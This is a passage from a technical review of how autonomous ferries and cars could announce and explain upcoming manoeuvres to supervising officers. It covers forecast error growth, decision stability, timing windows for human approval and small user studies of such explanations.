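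Officers may also prefer something the planner cannot do. In one of the trials by Jose and colleagues, three of the four mariners declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels and then pass in a way that breaks a rule. The planner could score that path, but not the radio call that would make it acceptable.

If the person's foil is unknown, the software can cover every possible foil. Winikoff's agent finds every action it could have taken instead and includes any reason that applies to at least one of them. This works when there are few alternatives. The ferry has 51, and the turn probably beats at least one of them on nearly every cost part, so the answer would list nearly all of the planner's cost parts.

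The other solution is to let the person choose. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* (Krarup et al., 2021) takes this approach with software that plans sequences of actions. A user asks why the plan contains one action rather than another. The software adds the user's alternative to the planning problem as a restriction, makes a new plan that obeys it, and shows how the two plans differ. If no plan can obey the restriction, that also answers the user's question.

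Jose and colleagues do something similar when they look for the best-scoring port turn, but they search only trajectories that the planner has already scored. This is faster than planning again, which helps when the officer has only a minute, but it limits the foils to those trajectories.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) places the work of Krarup and colleagues at the level of imagining, the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, above seeing and doing. At this level, a robot can work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. The review also describes robots that use simulators to replay a puzzling situation until they find its cause.

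### A reason based on a forecast

The ferry's message describes a comparison that the real planner has not yet made, whereas most explanations describe one that the system has already made. The software can only predict the positions to be compared, so the reason, that the cargo ship will pass at 50 metres, depends on the ship keeping its present course and speed. Stating this condition would help the officer, who can watch the ship to see whether it holds.

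The system can predict a turn correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the cargo ship turns away during that minute, and a fishing boat heading for the ferry appears from behind it. The ferry turns 15 degrees to starboard at the announced time, but to avoid the fishing boat. The officer, who approved the turn because of the cargo ship, may be watching the wrong vessel. A test that only counted whether announced turns took place would record this as a success.

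The software could catch such cases by repeating the comparison at the decision point, using the measured positions. If the vessel, the cost part or the distance had changed, it could correct the message and record the error.

Nobody can observe whether the ships would have passed at 50 metres, because the ferry turned. The software can replay the ferry's original route against the path the cargo ship actually took. But if the cargo ship's crew responded to the ferry's turn, their ship would have taken a different path if the ferry had not turned.

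The software can also test a reason before showing it. Johansen and colleagues propose making the planner more cautious by simulating other vessels at slightly different speeds and on courses three degrees to either side. The software could work out the reason in each simulation and show it with confidence only if it was the same in all of them. The ferry's reason would fail this test, because a three-degree error in the cargo ship's course would move it nearly 80 metres sideways in the five minutes before the ships pass. In one direction, that would increase the passing distance to about 130 metres, and the planner would not turn the ferry.

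## How far ahead can the simulated states be trusted?

The search for the ferry's turn depends on a five-minute forecast of both ships. Five things can make that forecast wrong:

- the measured positions and velocities at the start
- the model of how the ferry moves
- the wind and current
- what the cargo ship's crew intend to do
- how the crew react to the ferry

Simple formulas can describe how fast errors from measurements, models and weather grow, but a decision by the crew can make the simulated forecast wrong within seconds.

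### How errors grow

An error in a measured position doesn't grow by itself. If radar places the cargo ship 10 metres too far north but gets its velocity right, the forecast for five minutes ahead will also be 10 metres too far north.

An error in velocity grows in proportion to time. Johansen and colleagues tested their planner with errors of 1 m/s in another vessel's speed and 3 degrees in its course. For a vessel travelling at 10 m/s, these errors after one minute come to

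$$1 \times 60 = 60 \text{ m along its track}, \qquad 10 \times 60 \times \sin 3^\circ \approx 31 \text{ m across it}$$

After five minutes they are 300 and 157 metres.

If the vessel is steadily gaining or losing speed and the model leaves this out, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, where $a$ is the acceleration. Random accelerations partly cancel each other. Tengesdal and colleagues use a standard model of them in the software that tracks other vessels, and in that model they add a variance to the position of

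$$\sigma_a^2\,\frac{t^3}{3}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the strength of the accelerations. The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows with $t^{1.5}$.

| Error for a vessel at 10 m/s | Growth | After 60 s | After 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position wrong by 10 m | None | 10 m | 10 m |
| Speed wrong by 1 m/s | $t$ | 60 m | 300 m |
| Course wrong by 3° | $t$ | 31 m | 157 m |
| Random acceleration, $\sigma_a = 0.03$ | $t^{1.5}$ | 8 m | 90 m |
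| Steady acceleration of 0.01 m/s² | $t^2$ | 18 m | 450 m |

The steady acceleration is an invented figure. The random one is the highest value that Tengesdal and colleagues used to simulate vessels about 30 metres long. They also ran their tracker with a value of 0.5 to allow for fast manoeuvres. With that value, the same formula gives 134 metres after one minute and 1,500 metres after five. The forecast uncertainty therefore depends heavily on a setting that engineers choose.

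Over long periods the cube law overstates the variance, because a ship that has slowed down or sped up usually returns to its cruising speed. *WAY* (2025), a study of ships' destinations, notes that researchers have used models with this tendency, called mean-reverting models, to predict vessels' movements over hours. In such a model, the variance eventually grows only in proportion to time.

Errors in simulating the ferry's own motion matter more after the turn than before it, when the autopilot is following a known route. If the ferry takes 30 seconds longer to settle on its new course than the model predicts, it loses about 40 metres of the sideways distance it was meant to gain, and the officer who approved a pass at 400 metres would get one at about 360.

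Wind and current affect the ferry most during manoeuvres that reduce its control. According to Johansen and colleagues, an autopilot can generally compensate for them under way, but not when the ship stops or turns sharply. They simulated a ship overtaking a slower one while two vessels approached from each side, in a wind of 5 m/s. Stopping was unsafe because the ship might drift, so the planner made two turns to starboard. It would have stopped the ship and waited if its forecasts had left out the wind. An explanation based on a simulation without the wind would therefore have described the wrong manoeuvre.

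### What the other crew will do

A straight-line forecast is strange for a head-on encounter, because it assumes that the cargo ship will hold its course and only the ferry will manoeuvre, whereas Rule 14 requires both vessels to turn to starboard. Tengesdal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption has limitations in encounters between ships, where people expect manoeuvres.

Suppose the cargo ship turns 15 degrees to starboard twenty seconds after the officer's message appears. The forecast is accurate until that turn, but by the time the ships pass, the cargo ship will be about 360 metres further to the side than forecast, and the ferry will have no reason to turn.

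*Collision Avoidance with Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2021) separates uncertainty about another party's task, such as whether the cargo ship will continue along the fjord or turn into a harbour, from uncertainty about how it carries out the task, such as how sharply it turns. A wider margin around a single predicted path can deal with uncertainty about the execution. Two possible tasks need separate forecasts, because an average of the two would put the ship between the fjord and the harbour, where it will not be in either case.

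The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) similarly treats a vessel's destination, its intended manoeuvres and its responses to nearby traffic as separate things to predict. Information about any of them can make a long forecast more accurate. *Intent-Aware Probabilistic Trajectory Estimation for Collision Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Patterson, Lakshmanan and Hovakimyan, 2019) assumes a range of positions and velocities that an obstacle may be aiming for, which stops the uncertainty from growing without limit. If the cargo ship is heading for a harbour entrance, for example, its possible paths spread out at first and then converge. But if the assumed destination is wrong, the narrow forecast will be wrong too, and will look more certain than a wide one.

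In the officer's message, the prediction that the ferry will turn depends less on how the cargo ship's crew reacts than the prediction that it will pass at 400 metres. Until the decision point, the ferry stays on its route and gives the crew little to react to. After the ferry turns, the crew may respond by turning too, which could change the passing distance.

### Forecast errors at sea

Records of real voyages show how large these errors are in practice. Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EnvShip*, used AIS data from Denmark, the United States, Greece and Norway to compare forecasting methods. The simplest, dead reckoning, extends the ship's last reported speed and course in a straight line, much as the ferry's planner does. In Danish waters its errors were:

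| Length of forecast | Average error over the whole path |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 16 m |
| 6 minutes | 41 m |
| 10 minutes | 92 m |

At the end of the ten minutes, ships were on average 232 metres from their predicted positions.

Doubling the forecast from three minutes to six multiplied the error by 2.6. This is close to the factor of 2.8 expected if error grows with $t^{1.5}$, as in the random-acceleration model. Linear growth would give a factor of 2 and quadratic growth a factor of 4. If error grows with $t^{1.5}$ throughout the forecast, the average error would be about 7 metres after one minute and 80 metres after five.

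These averages mostly describe ships that were not avoiding other vessels. In four-fifths of the Danish test cases, no other vessel was within three kilometres. The error also depended strongly on how much the ship turned, averaging 26.5 metres over ten minutes for the straightest tracks and 382.5 metres for those with the most turning. Ma and colleagues sorted the tracks by each ship's actual future path, so a supervisor could not know in advance which figure applied.

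More advanced methods helped surprisingly little. In Danish waters, the best learned model reduced the average ten-minute error from 91.6 to 85.5 metres. In Norwegian waters, dead reckoning was more accurate than the best learned model, with an error of 108.4 metres compared with 127.5. Coastline information helped most where the coast restricted the ships' movements.

Adding more detail about a ship's motion can make a forecast worse. *NaviAIS* (Gui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the end of the longest forecast period, a forecast that assumed constant velocity was off by 955 metres, while one that assumed constant acceleration was off by 2,236 metres. Ships usually accelerate only briefly, but assuming constant acceleration extends that brief change far into the future.

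Published errors for learned models may also understate the error for a ship that was not in the training data. *Protocol before progress* (Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, 2026) tested several learned models on one-hour forecasts. In waters left out of their training, models that used absolute map positions had errors five to eight times those of a constant-velocity forecast. A version that used positions relative to the ship had errors no more than 1.2 times those of the constant-velocity forecast.

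They also criticise a common way of scoring forecasts, in which a model makes 16 predictions and only the one closest to the truth counts. Scoring this way reduced the measured error of one leading model by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. They got much of the same reduction by adding random noise to a constant-velocity forecast and picking the best of 16. The ferry's software has to choose a forecast before anyone knows which is closest, so the officer would not benefit from that improvement.

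*ShipTraj-R1* (2026) uses a language model to forecast ships' tracks up to 20 seconds ahead, but acknowledges that collision avoidance needs much longer forecasts.

### The planner's discount for distant dangers

The ferry's planner already makes some allowance for unreliable forecasts. Its risk term includes the factor

$$\frac{1}{|t-t_0|^p}$$

where $t_0$ is the time at which it plans and $t$ the time of the predicted danger. Johansen and colleagues typically set $p$ to 1, so a danger four minutes away has a quarter of the weight of the same danger one minute away. They give two reasons for this. Forecasts of other vessels are usually more accurate in the short term, and there is less time to act on a danger that is close.

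When the planner runs inside a simulation, the factor no longer reflects the age of the data. This is an inference from the formula, and neither Johansen and colleagues nor Jose and colleagues discuss it. On each pass, the planner treats the simulated time as the present, so $t_0$ moves forward with the simulation and the factor does not discount the errors that have built up by then.

Suppose a fishing boat will be closest to the ferry 30 seconds after the decision point, which is 60 seconds away. In the simulation, the danger has a weight of 1/30. But the forecast of the boat's position is based on measurements that will be 90 seconds old by then, and discounting for their full age would give 1/90. For the cargo ship, which passes four minutes after the decision point, the weights are 1/240 and 1/300, so the difference is much smaller.

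The software should not correct the weight, because the aim is to predict what the real planner will do. When the real planner reaches the decision point, it will also give the fishing boat a weight of 1/30, but it will have newer measurements. A high danger score in the simulation therefore does not indicate how reliable the forecast is, and the software has to calculate that separately.

The size of the effect depends on the form of the discount. Tengesdal and colleagues use an exponential weight, $e^{-T/6}$, where $T$ is the time in seconds until the vessels are closest. This weight grows about 22,000-fold when $T$ falls by 60 seconds. A danger four minutes away therefore has almost no weight, so the planner would probably turn the vessel later, based on a shorter forecast.

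### A wrong position or a wrong decision

A small error in the cargo ship's predicted position may reverse the ferry's decision, while a large one may not change it. With the scores in the earlier example, the ferry turns if the planner forecasts that it will come within about 60 metres of the cargo ship. The forecast distance given in the message is 50 metres, only about 10 metres inside that threshold.

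Suppose the cargo ship's speed or course is slightly different from the first measurement, and the real planner has measured it correctly by the time it decides. With the same simplified scores, the results would be:

| True motion of the cargo ship | Closest distance on the original route | What the ferry does |
|---|---|---|
| As first measured, 5 m/s | 50 m | Turns after 60 s |
| 1 m/s faster | 50 m | Turns after 30 s |
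| 1 m/s slower | 50 m | Turns after 90 s |
| 3° further towards the ferry's route | About 30 m, on the other side | Turns after 55 s |
| 3° further away from it | About 130 m | Holds course |

A speed error of 1 m/s puts the cargo ship 300 metres from its predicted position after five minutes, but the ferry still turns to starboard. A course error of 3 degrees moves the cargo ship much less but can cancel the ferry's turn. Even an error of about 0.4 degrees, which moves the ship 10 metres, would be enough if it were in the wrong direction.

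The planner's scores don't show this. At the decision point, holding course scores more than twice as much as turning, but those 10 metres remove the whole difference because the score depends on the fourth power of the distance. To find out whether a decision is stable, the software has to change the inputs and run the planner again.

The speed errors don't change the manoeuvre, but they affect whether the officer is warned in time to refuse it. An officer who needs 40 seconds to read the message and refuse is too late if the turn comes after 30 seconds. If the turn would come after 90 seconds, a search that looks only 60 seconds ahead would not have found it yet.

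A constant measurement error, by contrast, leaves the predicted decision correct but makes the stated reason inaccurate. If the radar is wrong about the cargo ship's course by the same 3 degrees throughout, the simulated planner and the real one make the same mistake, so the ferry turns exactly as announced. The passing distances in the message are still wrong, because they depend on how the ships will actually move and not just on what the planner will decide.

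### Testing the decision with other futures

Repeating the search with small changes, as in the table, is an easy way to measure stability. In four of the five cases the ferry turns to starboard 30 to 90 seconds from now. The officer could see "Turn to starboard likely in 30 to 90 seconds" instead of a precise time that the data do not support. The four cases out of five don't imply an 80% probability, because somebody chose the cases by hand and they are not equally likely.

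Johansen and colleagues tested the more cautious version of their planner, which includes such changes when it scores each behaviour. In one crowded crossing, the basic planner steered a safe but fragile path between the other vessels. With errors of 1 m/s and 3 degrees added in each direction, the cautious version stopped the ship and let the others pass.

The researchers also added futures in which another vessel turns to starboard, as the rules may require. Since nobody knows when it will turn, the planner needs a separate future for each possible moment. In a test with one vessel overtaking the ship and another crossing from starboard, the basic planner would have made a series of course changes that the researchers describe as very unpredictable. The extended planner slowed down for a while and then made a single turn. This plan would also be easier to announce and explain.

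Close decisions remain a problem even with these additions. If the ferry's planner rated every behaviour by its worst simulated future, 3 degrees of error over four minutes would add 63 metres to its safety margin, so the ferry would turn for ships predicted to pass within about 120 metres instead of 60. A cargo ship predicted to pass at 50 metres would then be a clear case, but one predicted to pass at 120 metres would be as uncertain as the 50-metre case was before.

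Tengesdal and colleagues replaced the hand-picked errors with a probability. Their planner draws 100 possible positions and velocities for each vessel from the tracker's estimate, extends each one in a straight line, and estimates the probability of a collision from how many enter a safety zone around the ship. In a simple test, a vessel was due to pass 45 metres from a stationary ship. With standard errors of 5 metres in position and 2 m/s in velocity in each direction, the estimated probability peaked just above 0.3.

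In a scene with 13 other vessels, the original planner turned to port, in slight breach of the rules, while the probabilistic one turned to starboard. The tracker gives each newly detected vessel a speed of zero until it has more measurements. The original planner treated those speeds as certain, but the probabilistic planner allowed for errors in them. In a head-on test, the tracker had the other vessel drifting sideways in the wrong direction for the first 37 seconds, so an explanation produced in that time would have started from a wrong estimate of that vessel's motion.

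The researchers deliberately made these tests difficult by setting the tracker to expect much larger measurement errors than actually occurred. The results show that uncertainty can reverse a decision, but not how often it would do so with a well-tuned tracker.

Their planner also keeps the uncertainty constant throughout its 200-second forecast. They admit that it should grow, but argue that other ships will react and that new measurements will reduce it. This makes sense for a planner that can revise its plan every five seconds, but it is less suitable for an officer who has to approve a turn now, because the new measurements have not arrived yet.

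The ferry's software could apply the same sampling to the whole search. It would draw 100 versions of the cargo ship's motion, run the search for each, and report how many led to a turn. That would take about 16 million simulation steps instead of 160,000, but the 100 searches could run in parallel. The result would depend on which versions were drawn. If none of them had the cargo ship's crew turning to starboard, the ferry might not turn even if all 100 searches led to a turn.

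Noise alone can also change a planner's decisions. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) reports that the ship's path wobbled slightly in sea trials of another planner, most likely because of noise in the estimated motion of another vessel, and suggests a higher penalty for changing course. The ferry's planner has such a penalty, which Johansen and colleagues included to make the ship more predictable to others. Raising it would probably make announced decisions more reliable too, but the ship would also be slower to correct a bad one.

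### Regions that widen with time

Software can show a region that should contain the ship instead of a single predicted position. The region is calibrated if it contains the ship as often as it is supposed to, such as 95% of the time. Many neural networks that predict movement do not provide calibrated uncertainty, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026).

A method called conformal prediction can add it afterwards. For the cargo ship, engineers could take 99 past five-minute forecasts, measure how far each was from the truth, and sort the errors by size. A circle drawn around a new forecast, with the 95th smallest error as its radius, will contain the ship's true position at least 95% of the time, provided the new case is like the old ones. They would repeat this for forecasts of one minute, two minutes and so on, and the circles would grow with the errors.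 The survey describes a receding-horizon planner that keeps its vehicle out of such regions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies the method to cars on motorways. The model's predicted regions were meant to contain the cars 95% of the time. The actual rate differed substantially from this before calibration and matched it closely afterwards. The regions were small for short forecasts and grew as the forecasts approached the five-second limit.

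The 95% is an average over all cases, so coverage may be lower in the dangerous ones. In the Danish data, errors for turning ships were 14 times as large as for those on the straightest tracks. A circle based mainly on ships going straight could contain 95% of ships overall and still miss most of those that turn. Engineers can calibrate separately for different kinds of situation, as *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does for cars, but the software then has to recognise the situation before the turn begins.

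In one example from that study, the predicted position was close to the real one at five seconds. At seven seconds, the prediction still had the car going straight, but the real car was turning left. The 80% region did not include the car's real position, and the 90% region barely did. The researchers warn that an early mistake about a driver's intention can make all later predictions unusable.

### Seconds on the road

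Forecasts for cars are useful for much shorter periods than those for ships. In *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction*, Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) predicted when a nearby car would move into the lane of a simulated automated vehicle. In the case they examined, the prediction came about 2.5 seconds before the car crossed the lane marking. In their earlier work, predictions came 3 to 4 seconds ahead in other situations.

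This was enough for the automated vehicle to avoid the crash, either by braking or by changing lanes. With the prediction, it braked about 3.5 seconds before the collision would have happened, compared with 0.97 seconds before the collision without it. These figures come from one representative run out of three for each way of driving, so they show what is possible but not how reliable the predictions are.

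Drivers typically need two or three seconds just to resume control, so a supervisor would need more warning than that. An explanation such as "Braking because the car on the right will move into this lane" could prepare the driver for the braking, but would rarely leave time to judge the decision and refuse it. On the road, the events that most need an explanation may become predictable too late for the system to ask for approval.

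### Learned driving simulators

A car that steers from camera images needs a simulation that produces images. Researchers now train neural networks called world models to do this. Given recent video and a planned action, a world model generates the next moments of video, then generates more from that output, so small errors can accumulate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that several techniques reduce this problem but none eliminates it.

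Simulated images often deteriorate within seconds. *Drift-Resistant Navigation World Model with Anchored Epipolar Guidance* (2026) found that images from one earlier model became noticeably worse after four seconds, while its own model held up better in tests of up to 16 seconds. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) scored generated driving videos by how much they differed statistically from real ones. For one public model, the score rose from 389 in the first ten seconds to 464 in a later ten-second window.

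Newer models drift less. *Orbis 2* (2026) reports greater stability than all the models it was compared with. *HorizonDrive* (2026) kept image quality steady over 19 consecutive video segments, while a competing method got steadily worse.

A simulated video can look realistic and still show the wrong events. For example, a video in which the car ahead keeps going can look as realistic as one in which it brakes, but only one leads to the right prediction of what the automated car will do. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that researchers have no standard test of how long a world model stays stable, so their claims are hard to compare. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) calls for tests that connect the quality of long videos to actual failures, such as collisions and cars leaving the road.

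Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested whether world models generate the events themselves. They used a conventional simulator to create 186 short scenes with events such as a car emerging from a side street or another vehicle cutting in. Two world models received the first 1.5 seconds of each scene and a new path for the automated car, and generated the next second. The researchers compared the result with two reference videos, one with the event and one without it. A score of 1 meant a match with the first video, and 0 a match with the second.

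The models scored 0.38 and 0.31 overall, so their videos were more like the scenes in which nothing happened. The videos looked fluent but often left out the emerging car or put it in the wrong place.

The failure is understandable, because the opening of the video often gave no sign of the car. Zhang and colleagues improved the scores to 0.70 and 0.67 by giving the models information from the later part of the original recording. This can work for their purpose, investigating accidents afterwards, but an ahead-of-time explanation has no later recording to draw on. Hidden vehicles therefore limit forecasts however good the model is, sometimes within a second. The fishing boat behind the cargo ship would cause the same problem.

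World models can also predict dangers that do not exist. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) trains driving software partly inside a world model, which predicts a numerical reward for each step of driving. When the model received the actions from an actual run, its average reward error grew from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. It also overestimated how often the car would crash or leave the road. Explanations based on such a model might repeatedly predict emergency braking that the car then has no reason to carry out.

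### Setting the time limit

Jose and colleagues do not derive their time limit, and could not have found one from their tests, which used simplified traffic.

Engineers could use recorded voyages to set a limit on how far ahead the simulated states are trusted. For every turn the planner made, they would run the search on the measurements available 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds earlier and check whether it predicted the turn. They would also count the turns that the search predicted but the planner never made. The limit would be the longest lead time at which missed turns and false predictions were both acceptably rare. It would probably be shorter in a busy harbour than on an open fjord. The software could also shorten it for a particular encounter when small changes to the inputs led to different decisions.

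The same records would show how early or late the announced turns came, so the message could give a calibrated range of times. The passing distances need a separate check. Close to the decision point, the simulated planner and the real one have nearly the same measurements and will almost always agree on the turn, but the ships will still be four minutes from passing each other. A 3-degree error in the cargo ship's course puts its predicted position off by 79 metres when they pass if the forecast starts now, and by 63 metres if it starts at the decision point. Waiting a minute therefore makes the predicted turn much more reliable, but only slightly improves the predicted distance that the message gives as the reason for the turn.

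## When should the explanation be shown, and what does it cost the supervisor?

The longer the ferry's software waits, the more reliable its forecast of the turn becomes, but the less time the officer has to judge it. A well-timed explanation therefore has a lead time $L$ between two limits:

$$T_{\text{need}} < L < T_{\text{stable}}$$

$T_{\text{need}}$ is the time the supervisor needs for a useful response, including the time the vehicle takes to carry out a command. $T_{\text{stable}}$ is the longest lead time at which the predicted decision is still reliable enough to announce. The window for showing the explanation is the range of lead times between these limits. If $T_{\text{need}}$ is longer than $T_{\text{stable}}$, the window is empty.

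Both limits vary from case to case, so designers have to choose targets, and stricter targets make the window narrower. For example, a designer might set the lower limit so that 95% of officers can respond in time and the upper limit so that 90% of announced turns take place.

### A wide window and an empty one

Suppose a tanker lies at anchor on the ferry's route. Because the tanker isn't moving, the software can predict the ferry's turn ten minutes ahead almost as reliably as one minute ahead, if the simulation runs that far. An officer on the bridge needs 40 seconds to refuse the turn, or 100 seconds to start a different manoeuvre, so any lead time between about two and ten minutes would work.

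This window is wide enough for most captains who are elsewhere on board. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, captains recalled that in their most recent emergency they took over in 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. For routine calls, they said they would need 6.1 minutes. The researchers presume that captains hurry to the bridge whatever the reason for the call and learn how urgent it is only when they arrive. Captains could learn this sooner from a message that gave the reason and the time remaining.

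Now suppose a fishing boat appears from behind the cargo ship, and the ferry will turn in 20 seconds to avoid it. No earlier search could have found this turn, and the officer needs 40 seconds to refuse it, so the window is empty. This may be the usual case on the road, since the lane-change predictions described earlier came only two to four seconds ahead.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested time limits of this size with remotely supervised ships. In a simulator, 32 gamers and navigators had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant dealt with one event that the automation detected and handed over, and one that they had to notice themselves. They performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, worse with three ships than with one, and worse without a decision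 support system. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. The experiment doesn't show that 60 seconds is enough.

Heavy traffic narrows the window for showing an explanation. The officer needs it earlier because there are more vessels to consider, but an earlier explanation is more likely to be wrong because any of those vessels can change course and reverse the predicted decision. Explanations are therefore hardest to time when a supervisor is most likely to want one.

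### What to do when no lead time works

A vaguer message can stay reliable for longer. "Turning 15° to starboard in 60 seconds" depends on exactly what the cargo ship does, whereas "Traffic ahead, a manoeuvre is likely in the next three minutes" will be right across many possible outcomes. The officer can't approve or refuse a specific manoeuvre based on the second message, but can go to the window and look. In the DFKI driving study, plain advance notice produced the lowest ratings of time pressure.

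The system also needs a default for when the officer hasn't answered by the decision point. In Jose and colleagues' design, the supervisor can approve the manoeuvre or take over, and silence does neither. If silence counts as refusal, the ferry will stay on a course that passes 50 metres from a cargo ship. If it counts as consent, the ferry will turn, perhaps towards a small boat that the radar missed.

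One reasonable rule is to choose whichever action is easier to correct afterwards. That would usually favour the turn, because the officer can interrupt a 15-degree turn but can't undo a collision. However, the officer would then have only a veto, so the system would go ahead with every action if the officer had fallen asleep. Asking for permission lowered trust in the Michigan experiment, and a system that acts unless someone objects avoids this, but higher trust is a poor reason to stop requiring the officer's approval.

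The third option is to slow down. Rule 8 of the collision regulations requires a vessel to reduce speed or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. In the original example, the ferry and the cargo ship start 3,000 metres apart and each travel at 5 metres per second. If the ferry immediately slows to 3 metres per second, they meet after 375 seconds instead of 300. The meeting enters the planner's four-minute forecast after 135 seconds instead of 60, so the officer gains 75 seconds.

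But slowing down has limits. Even if the ferry stopped immediately, the ships would meet after ten minutes, because the cargo ship would keep coming. A heavy ship also takes time to lose speed, and a stopped one may drift in the wind. Slowing down after the fishing boat has appeared would gain very little. The ferry would gain more by slowing at the early, vague warning, before it reached the place where small boats might be hidden.

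### Four officers and sixteen decisions

The study by Jose and colleagues comes closest to testing such explanations on the people who would use them. Its four participants held, or had held, certificates that qualify deck officers for management positions. Each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes. After a briefing, the officers watched four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions and wrote down whether they accepted or declined the manoeuvre the software proposed.

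The screen showed the proposed path, an alternative and the original route on a map. Beside the map, it showed the course and speed for each path, two short explanations comparing the proposal with the other paths, and a table of nearby vessels.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One vessel, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One vessel, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two vessels, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
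| Two vessels, both crossing | 3 | 1 |

The three mariners mentioned earlier, who declined the manoeuvre in the third encounter, wanted to contact the other vessels first. Talking to two other crews takes time, so an officer who wants to do that needs more lead time than one who only has to refuse.

The fourth officer accepted that manoeuvre. One participant told the researchers that the comparison with an alternative had made it easier to accept the proposal in the third encounter. This must have been the same officer, since nobody else accepted it. The explanation may have helped this officer recognise a good manoeuvre, or it may have persuaded them to accept one that three experienced colleagues thought unsuitable. The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so there is no way to tell which.

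Afterwards the officers answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral:

| Question | Response |
|---|---|
| How useful are the explanations for supervising the system? | Favourable |
| How useful are they for understanding its reasoning? | Favourable |
| How useful is an alternative in addition to the original route? | Favourable |
| Is the information sufficient for making the decision? | Uncertain |
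| How do the explanations affect the ability to react quickly? | Some added burden |
| What is the overall preference towards them? | Favourable |

The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the system but were unsure whether they were enough for making decisions. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because the screen lacked the electronic chart, radar plotting tools and camera view that navigators normally have. They also warn that people may rate a new tool highly just because it is new.

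Four people can give useful comments, but their average ratings are unreliable. If one officer had changed a rating from 10 to 0, the average would have fallen by 2.5 points. Even if all four had liked the explanations, the result would be statistically compatible with only 40% of officers liking them.

The design also leaves the main questions about timing open. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether officers decide better with explanations than without them. Participants could pause and rewind the videos, so nobody had to finish reading before a deadline. The researchers also did not vary the lead time. Because the simulated traffic was predictable, the officers never saw a forecast fail.

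### Seconds and effort

The question about reacting quickly was the study's only evidence on workload. Jose and colleagues interpret the answers as a sign of higher workload, probably because the explanations gave officers more to process. But a message can slow people down without making their work feel harder.

A larger experiment measured situation awareness and mental workload separately. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four levels of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs.

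More information improved the navigators' situation awareness and did not increase their mental workload. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. The officers in the smaller study may have noticed the same delay, since they reported a drawback when asked about quick reactions.

The delay raises $T_{\text{need}}$. If the reason takes ten extra seconds to read, an officer who needed 40 seconds now needs 50. This hardly matters with a lead time of 60 seconds, but with 45 seconds the officer no longer has time to refuse. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in time-critical applications.

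Complex traffic slowed the navigators and increased their workload at every level of information, but it did not reduce their understanding of the system's reasoning when the display showed enough of it. Reasons seem to help most in complex traffic, when navigators also have the least time to spare.

Studies in other fields mostly agree that information about a system's reasoning doesn't have to add to workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military and none at sea. It found a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, with no extra workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and the kind of system.

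Whether transparency helps may depend a good deal on the kind of system. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on nuclear plant automation. More transparent displays helped operators in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where it took over whole procedures. Software that steers a ship through an encounter resembles the automation in the third experiment more than it resembles a controller for a single pump or valve.

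### Always, on a trigger or on request

If explanations take up the supervisor's time, the system could show fewer of them. One of the four officers paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times in complex situations with several ships. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues propose studying explanations that appear only when the supervisor asks for them.

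People also disagree about which situations need an explanation. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, 18 people watched 38 short driving clips as if they were passengers and rated how necessary an explanation was, from 1 to 10. Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22. Ratings were most consistent for a clip of sudden braking (a standard deviation of 2.11) and least consistent for a clip of a car gradually speeding up (3.41). Participants the researchers classed as aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower than those classed as cautious.

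A simple trigger such as "explain near-crashes" would miss most of what people wanted. The correlation between a near-crash and the perceived need for an explanation was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict from video when an explanation was necessary, but its best score was 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guesses scored 0.54. Software that relied on it would often give no explanation when a passenger wanted one.

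*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), an experiment at Texas Tech University, compared constant and selective messages. Forty-one people sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car and watched the road, did a counting task on a phone or watched a video. In one condition a voice announced every event immediately. In the other, the researchers had decided in advance whether the voice would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing.

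| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Every event | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Communication interrupted me | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Communication was useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The large drop in interruption is convincing, but the 0.59-point gain in appropriateness is less so. For an approaching emergency vehicle, both conditions gave the same message at the same moment, yet their interruption ratings differed by 0.56 points. This suggests that ratings can differ by nearly as much as the appropriateness gain even when the message and its timing are the same.

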